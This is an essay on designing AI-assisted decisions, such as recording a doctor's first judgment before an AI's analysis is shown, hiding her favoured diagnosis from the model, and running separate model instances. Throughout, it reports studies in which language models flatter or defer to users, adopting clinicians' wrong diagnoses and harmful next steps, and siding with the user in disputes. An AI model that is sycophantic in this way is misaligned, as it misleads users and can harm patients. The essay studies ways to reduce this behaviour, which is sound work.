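1. The software sends the case to the model without anything the doctor thinks about it.
2. It saves the model's analysis and keeps it hidden.
3. The doctor records a first judgment.
4. The software shows the saved analysis, word for word.

The AI's analysis and the doctor's judgment can happen in either order, or at the same time, as long as neither affects the other. The doctor's judgment couldn't affect the analysis from the X-ray tool at Mars, because the tool was a conventional prediction model that received only an image. A language model takes in whatever text it receives, so designers have to keep the doctor's judgment out of the input for its analysis.

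*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* suggests training doctors to get the AI's list of diagnoses before typing in their own, at least with models that conform easily. Its comparisons show why this should make the AI more independent, but they were simulations in which no doctors used the result. Doctors who read the list as soon as it appears may also anchor on it. Hiding the saved list until they have answered would address both the AI's conformity and the doctors' anchoring, but for language models this complete workflow is still a proposal.

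Other research also suggests that the hidden analysis would differ from what the model would tell the user directly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of people's opinions with their replies to those people. Models that disagreed with an opinion in the independent evaluation often partly agreed with it in the reply.

The software must save the model's analysis before the model can revise it. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then showed them a wrong diagnosis and asked them to reconsider. Answering first did not protect the models from being swayed. On 600 medical exam cases, their final answers were right 51.5 percent of the time on average when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to medically untrained neighbors, and 29.8 percent when it was attributed to experienced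 clinicians. Most of the seven were small or specialized models, and the wording of the two versions differed in other ways. But when only the description of the source changed, GPT-5-mini still did worse with clinicians (64.9 percent correct) than with neighbors (71.8 percent). Such a system may therefore be most easily misled by doctors, the people most likely to use it.

The doctor's view can still reach the AI in other ways. If she writes the case summary herself, she may leave out findings that don't fit her diagnosis, or mention that she ordered a test to confirm it. A chatbot's memory may also contain her view. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested personal advice with and without users' past conversations and memory profiles, and found that this context often made models more agreeable. So opening a new chat may not be enough if the software carries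 over stored information about the user.

### Using a separate instance to compare

The doctor can compare the two opinions herself. If she wants the AI's help, the software can give the saved analysis and her judgment to a second instance of the model, a fresh copy with its own input. The first instance never receives her judgment, so the comparison can't bias its analysis.

The closest test of this design is Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and gave two models both sides of each, varying only which side was the user's and which came first. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the user. Its average bias roughly means that, in a dispute where it would otherwise have sided with each party equally often, it would have sided with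 the user about 99 percent of the time.

Instructions did not reliably remove the bias. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine it didn't know, reduced the bias but left it large. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect, so that in the same toss-up it would have sided with the user only about 5 percent of the time. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed heavily biased with every instruction.

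Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer of a copy that had seen the same dispute without knowing which side was the user's. This worked much better, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent of the time when it didn't. A comparison written by an instance that knows the doctor's view may be biased in the same way, so the software should show her the original analysis as well. The software should also start the separate instance itself, because models that could choose whether to consult a copy rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

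Both models were well behind the best available when the study came out, and the disputes were about fairness, so there were no correct answers to check against. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make better decisions when the analysis and the comparison come from separate AI instances.

### Hiding the favorite

An AI model needs a person's options to give evidence for and against them, but the software can hide which options are the person's by mixing in others. Suppose a doctor examining a skin lesion favors basal cell carcinoma and is also considering actinic keratosis. The software adds melanoma and one or two other conditions from the saved analysis, shuffles the list, and asks a fresh instance of the model for the evidence for and against each condition. It then shows the doctor the results with her two options at the top.

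Christian and Mazor's experiment tested the principle by labeling the two sides of each dispute only with random letters. The blinded copies couldn't favor the user, because nothing in the text showed which side was the user's. Applying the method to a diagnostic aid is still a proposal and would be harder. The AI may infer that somebody suggested an unusual diagnosis if the other four are common. The added diagnoses also have to be plausible, or the doctor's options will look good by comparison.

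Even if the person's favorite is hidden, the AI still sees which options they mentioned. In the simulations with clinicians' lists, models adopted many of the listed diagnoses even though they were told to do their own analysis. It is therefore safer to use the shuffled list only to gather evidence, and to use the saved analysis to see what the AI would have suggested without the list.

### When the model has to see the user's view

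None of this is possible in an ordinary chat, where people type what they think and ask for a reaction, but changing the wording may help. According to a summary of *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, models are more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and become more sycophantic as the user sounds more certain. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, a doctor could ask "Could this be basal cell carcinoma?" instead of writing "I think this is basal cell carcinoma."

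Admitting doubt had a similar effect in the medical simulations. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, the three models tested regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost to lists without the correct diagnosis, and they still benefited from good lists. But in Parikh's experiment, a tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than a confident "right?" from nearly every model. The tasks were very different, and "maybe?" can be read as asking only whether an option is reasonable. Still, designers would be unwise to assume that the same wording will work everywhere.

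Another option, which takes more computing, is to run the model many times and keep only the advice that recurs. The medical simulations included harmful next steps in some of the clinicians' lists. On average, the models repeated 32 percent of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5 percent in more than half of them. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs would have removed most of the dangerous copying, but also about a fifth of the helpful steps. It would have helped much less with GPT-4o, which repeated 30 percent of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

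## What should people be asked for, when, and at what cost?

For most decisions, it makes sense to ask people for an answer and how sure they are of it after they have studied the case but before they see the AI's output. It also makes sense to let them say "I don't know". Asking for reasons is worth the extra time only if somebody will use them. These suggestions rest partly on argument, because few experiments seem to have varied what people enter. Asking for a first judgment also takes time and patience, so designers may want to require it only in some cases. Researchers have tested systems that adapt to the user, but these mostly change the kind of AI help rather than when people are asked for a first judgment.

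### An answer, a rating or a reason

An answer alone is the quickest thing to ask for. It shows whether someone later switched to the AI's answer, but not how sure they were at first. A radiologist who is certain that a finding is absent and one who can't decide may both click "absent". The second has more reason to listen to the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues' results also suggest.

A confidence rating takes a few more seconds and records how sure the person is of their answer. It also supplies the probability needed to combine the person's answer with the AI's by formula. Once the correct answers are known, the ratings can reveal overconfidence.

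Typing out reasons takes longer still. Reasons help a colleague who has to settle a disagreement, and an AI can respond to them too. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores an AI whose output builds on the user's own reasons for a decision. The risk is sycophancy, because a doctor's reasons give a language model more of her view to agree with than her answer alone. Writing reasons might also make people more stubborn, because they then have an argument to defend. Asking them for the best evidence against their answer could limit this, but it requires more typing.

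People can also be asked too early. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants rated products before reading any reviews, and the AI summaries still swayed them. A first judgment is more useful if people have already seen the evidence they would normally use.

### Room for "I don't know"

If a form doesn't let people decline to answer, some will guess, and they may then defend the guess as if it were an opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how often people decline to answer when an AI is available. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline any of them. The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose details that online texts rarely mention. The model,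 Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In a repeat that used prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Some people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining:

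| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence rated | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no confidence rating | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

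Without money at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got only about a third as many right. The AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone, as well as to questions they would otherwise have answered with "I don't know". People with the AI were also much more confident, with an average rating of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

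When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely declined. The averages in the fourth row of the table imply that people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following an AI that is nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation, but people had no easy way of knowing that it was wrong. Someone who believes that chatbots are usually right has little reason to say "I don't know" once a chatbot has answered. Collins made a similar argument about people who followed an AI that researchers had described as accurate. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the AI were usually correct.

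People in these experiments rarely said "I don't know" once they could get an answer from an AI. This suggests that a designer who wants to learn where people have no view should offer that option before the AI's answer is available. The software could then send those cases to a colleague instead of treating a guess as an independent opinion. The experiments don't test deciding first, though, because nobody in them had to answer before the AI's answer became available.

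The drawback is that people can also use "I don't know" as an easy way to skip the step. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so some people who declined without the AI may have been avoiding effort rather than admitting ignorance. A designer could instead ask for a best guess and a confidence rating, since a guess with 5 percent confidence conveys much the same information as "I don't know".

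But asking people how confident they are may itself encourage guessing. When there was no AI and no money at stake, people declined only 17 percent of the questions in the experiment that asked for confidence, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other four. The researchers raise this possibility, but different people took part in each experiment, so the difference may have another cause.

### Keeping the original answer

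If people can overwrite their first judgment after seeing the AI's output, the system ends up with a single answer, and nobody can tell how much the AI influenced it. People also have less reason to take the question seriously when they know they can erase a careless answer. Locking the first judgment avoids both problems, provided people can still give a different final answer.

The main argument against locking first judgments is that people may become defensive about an answer that stays on file. A doctor may also have an innocent reason to change the entry, such as a misclick or a new test result. A reasonable compromise is to allow corrections until the AI's output appears and to save any later change as a separate entry, with the time and the new information. The hospital could also limit who sees individual first judgments, so that changing one's mind doesn't look like admitting failure.

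### Clicking to get past the question

People who don't want to decide first can enter anything that gets them to the next screen. This takes a second or two, and they can then adopt the AI's answer as they would have done anyway.

Accuracy is a poor way to catch people who leave the default answers in place. Suppose one of the radiologists at Mars had left every slider at its default, which marked every finding absent. Only about 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so she would have been right about 93 percent of the time. The radiologists who did decide first finished with 90 percent. She would have looked like one of the best readers in the group, but checking what share of the real findings she reported would have shown that she missed all of them.

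The simplest precaution is to have no default answer, so that people must at least choose. A designer can then look for answers that come too fast, hardly vary from case to case, or are unrelated to the correct ones. Such answers are more suspicious if the same person's final answers nearly always match the AI's. Researchers already use checks like these to exclude inattentive participants, as Buçinca and colleagues did in the meal task. A hospital could also mix in a few past cases with obvious answers.

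Speed is harder to interpret at work than in an experiment, because an expert may need only a glance. It is fairer to compare each person's speed with and without AI. If a radiologist takes two minutes to read a scan when no AI is available and five seconds when she knows the AI's answer is coming, her first judgments probably have little value.

Written answers need a human reader, or at least a carefully tested program. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to have GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 check which replies amounted to "I don't know", but both were too unreliable.

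For longer work, how people use the AI's text may be more revealing than what they enter beforehand. *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes a 2026 study in which 77 people did three short tasks with an assistant that made plausible mistakes. People who accepted the mistakes pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs. Those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the pasted text. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that pasting less would make anyone more careful.

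### Asking only some of the time

Requiring a first judgment on every case probably encourages people to answer with little thought, and it wastes effort on cases where the AI is almost certainly right. A designer could require it only when the AI is unsure, when a mistake would be serious, or when the user seems to trust the AI too much.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested the last of these ideas with a pause instead of a first judgment. When users' trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its recommendation before making a final decision, which reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. In another version, users whose trust fell below 5 saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the recommendation, to encourage them to take it more seriously. This did not reduce underreliance. So a brief pause may make trusting people more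 careful, but it doesn't seem to make skeptical people more open to advice.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that chose what kind of help to give with each decision. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible and lose weight. The system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, let participants click a button for help, or give no help.

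To find out when each kind of help worked best, the researchers first assigned help largely at random to 142 people. They then used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the best results in each situation. The situations differed in whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far and whether the person enjoyed demanding mental work (Need for Cognition). One version of the system aimed for correct decisions and another for people's learning.

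People made more correct decisions with the version that aimed for correct decisions than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. This held in experiments with 316 and then 964 people, both for those high in Need for Cognition and for those low in it. In the first experiment, people high in the trait were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the AI alone. In the second, people low in the trait were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the AI.

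It achieved this largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which was possible because the researchers had planned the AI's mistakes and the system could tell those situations from others. A real system would have to use the AI's confidence, a much less reliable guide, so the gain at work would probably be smaller.

The experiments also showed that people often don't look at advice they have to request. When people could click to see the AI's suggestion, those high in Need for Cognition did so 52 percent of the time. Those low in it did so only 21 percent of the time, so they usually decided without the AI's help.

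These results support adapting to the person and the case, but they do not show that a first judgment is worth adapting, because deciding first was not one of the four options. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes another tool, Modiste, that learns which form of support suits each person with no prior information about them. The same approach could in principle learn who benefits from deciding first, but it would need feedback on which decisions were correct.

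A simpler approach is to ask for a first judgment on a random sample of cases. If a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year and has to decide first on one in ten, the hospital gets 500 first judgments. If 80 percent of them are right, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, small enough for the hospital to notice a fall of 5 or 6 points from one year to the next. This protects her from bad advice on only a tenth of her cases. But it shows whether her own judgment is getting worse, and it takes a tenth of the time that deciding first on every scan would.

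### Longer work with chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot for a report often has no single answer to record beforehand. Many chatbots now show the steps they plan to take, which gives the user something shorter to check than the finished text.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as finding the main themes in product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had already produced a plan and a draft for each task. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the error carried over into the draft.

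People saw the plan and the draft and rated how ready both were to use. One group then had to choose a step of the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

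The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group given what-if questions. None of the forcing questions did clearly better than clicking "Proceed". In one of the researchers' statistical models, people gave less accurate feedback after the assumption questions than in the control group. That model also ranks the tasks in reverse order of difficulty, so someone may have coded accuracy backwards. If so, the result would favor the assumption questions. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

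Its results on effort are more encouraging. People found the tasks about equally demanding with and without the questions. They had to examine the assumptions behind only one step but examined more than one on average, so most don't seem to have treated the questions as just something to get past.

In separate interviews with 12 people, seven opened the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The forcing questions often led people to return to the source material, and this may be the most useful effect of such questions.

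By the time the questions appeared, though, people had already seen the AI's work and formed an opinion of it. A decide-first version would start before the AI writes anything. The user could skim the product reviews and note the most common complaints, or list what the finished report has to contain. She could then check the plan against her notes. This is more work than choosing an assumption from a list, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test it.

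### Ideas before prompts

In the Time article *This Simple Rule Can Keep AI From Doing All Your Thinking*, Haupt (2026) advises people who are brainstorming to write down three ideas before asking an AI, so that they don't fixate on its suggestions.

Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *AI may quickly generate ideas* describes an experiment in which people working with ChatGPT came up with fewer unique ideas than people working with other people. This is some reason to worry that chatbots reduce originality, but the experiment didn't test whether the ChatGPT users would have been more original if they had written some ideas down first. It also gives no reason to ask for three ideas rather than two or ten.

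The argument for the rule is still fairly strong, because brainstorming avoids the main drawback of deciding first. Someone who has settled on a diagnosis has to give it up to accept a different one from the AI, and people often refuse. In brainstorming, a person who has written down three names for a product can add ten from a chatbot and keep all thirteen. Being stubborn about their own names does little harm until they have to choose, and by then they have at least three ideas that the chatbot didn't influence.

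### Who gets the blame

A recorded first judgment can change how other people see a mistake. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (*The American Journal of Managed Care*, 2026) reports a study in which 282 adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. In the case, a radiologist reported no bleeding on the brain scan of a patient with signs of a stroke, although an AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

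Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. The others read that he had interpreted it first without the AI and then with its feedback, and had reached the same conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 jurors (about 75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the second. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

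Jurors may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had been more careful. But in both cases the radiologist rejected the same correct warning, and the patient suffered the same harm. Deciding first may make radiologists reject correct warnings more often, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk with a workflow that leads to more of these errors.

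In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who worked on the study, says each practice has to decide for itself whether lower liability is worth longer reading times. He also reports that jurors were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly overruled an AI if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Telling jurors the AI's error rate would not add to reading time. The jurors gave individual verdicts on a short written story, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion, and the study didn't cover cases in which the AI also misses the problem.

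Outside the courtroom, the record of a doctor's first judgment helps a hospital find out what went wrong. If she dropped a correct judgment for the AI's wrong answer, the hospital may need to change how it presents the AI's advice. If her first judgment was also wrong, the AI only failed to correct her.

The same evidence can count against the doctor, because a record showing that she abandoned a correct diagnosis could look worse to a patient's lawyer than a record with only her final answer. If she expects this, she may enter a vague first judgment or refuse to change her mind. A hospital that wants honest first judgments therefore has a reason to use them mainly to study its workflow, not to judge individual doctors.

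Regulators also have an interest in such records. Harvard's engineering school reports Buçinca's view that rules requiring human oversight of AI, including the European Union's AI Act, tend to be based on the assumption that adding a person will reduce errors. An organization could test that assumption by using first judgments to measure how often its staff correct the AI and how often they just approve its answer.

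### Skill without the AI

Deciding before seeing AI advice could plausibly keep people's skills sharp, because they practice on every case. People often defend the habit for this reason, but no experiment seems to have tested it directly by having some people decide first and others see the advice first, then testing everyone later without AI. *Judge first, then ask* recommends deciding first, but says the benefit is greater accuracy on a single decision, not lasting skill.

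The closest evidence comes from Green and Chen's experiment, in which people who decided first seemed to learn from the model. But the people who saw the model's predictions immediately never had to make predictions without it afterwards, so they may have learned just as much.

In their exercise experiments, Buçinca and colleagues tested people's unaided skill before and after they used the AI. People who used the version of the system designed to improve learning didn't learn significantly more than people who were shown a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with this version than with the one designed to improve decision accuracy, but that result didn't replicate in the larger second experiment.

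In the second experiment, people low in Need for Cognition learned more when the AI gave only explanations than when it also gave recommendations, but they followed its mistakes more often. Working out the AI's answer from an explanation may teach people something and still lead them to the wrong answer. A workflow that improves people's skill could therefore make their immediate decisions worse, so learning and decision quality have to be judged separately.

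These tests had only six or nine questions and came minutes after the training. We can't infer from a few minutes of choosing exercises whether a radiologist keeps or loses her skill over five years of working with AI.

### Whose effort is it?

Requiring people to judge first overrides their own decision about how hard to think. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that explains reliance on AI as the result of people weighing pros and cons. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. On this view, someone who accepts a suggestion without much thought may have made a reasonable choice.

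Employees are sometimes right to want to skip deciding before they see the AI's advice. Suppose deciding first takes an extra two minutes per case, which costs the company $2 in employee time. In 100 cases, the AI is wrong five times, and deciding first leads the employee to catch one of those mistakes. The company then spends $200 to prevent one mistake, so the step isn't worth it if the mistake would cost less than $200. If deciding first also leads people to reject good advice, it is worth even less.

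The objection is weaker when the mistake harms someone else. If a doctor saves two minutes and misses a cancer, the patient suffers, and if a judge follows a mistaken risk score, the defendant may go to jail. Professions already require steps that individual members might skip, such as checklists before surgery, because other people also have a stake in the work.

People can also misjudge how much effort a case needs. In the film experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI got few answers right but were very confident, so they had little reason to think harder. Paying people for accuracy helped, which suggests that designers can sometimes change the incentives instead of requiring an extra step. But even when wrong answers cost them money, people with the AI did much worse than people without it.

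Another reply is that people often fail to think out of habit, not by choice. In a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a contributor who signs as Jessica expressed disappointment that simply interrupting people can improve their decisions. A commenter replied that interruption is harder than it sounds, because people go through their days without interrupting themselves. Someone who has drifted into approving every suggestion may be glad of a reminder to think.

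Jessica also warns that a simple nudge doesn't account for people's different reasons for not thinking. A tired nurse, a bored clerk and an expert who already knows the answer may all click through the same screen, but only some of them would benefit from stopping to think. Forcing people to think may also fail with those it is meant to help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

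Designers can give people some say over when a first judgment is worth the effort. They could let experienced users skip it on routine cases, but require it on a random sample and show each user how often their decisions were wrong when they skipped it. To help decide whether to keep the step at all, designers could follow another of Jessica's suggestions and compare more complicated designs with simply making people stop and think. If a 10-second pause prevents as many mistakes as a form that asks for an answer, a confidence rating and a reason, the form is hard to justify as a safeguard, though a pause leaves no first judgment on record.
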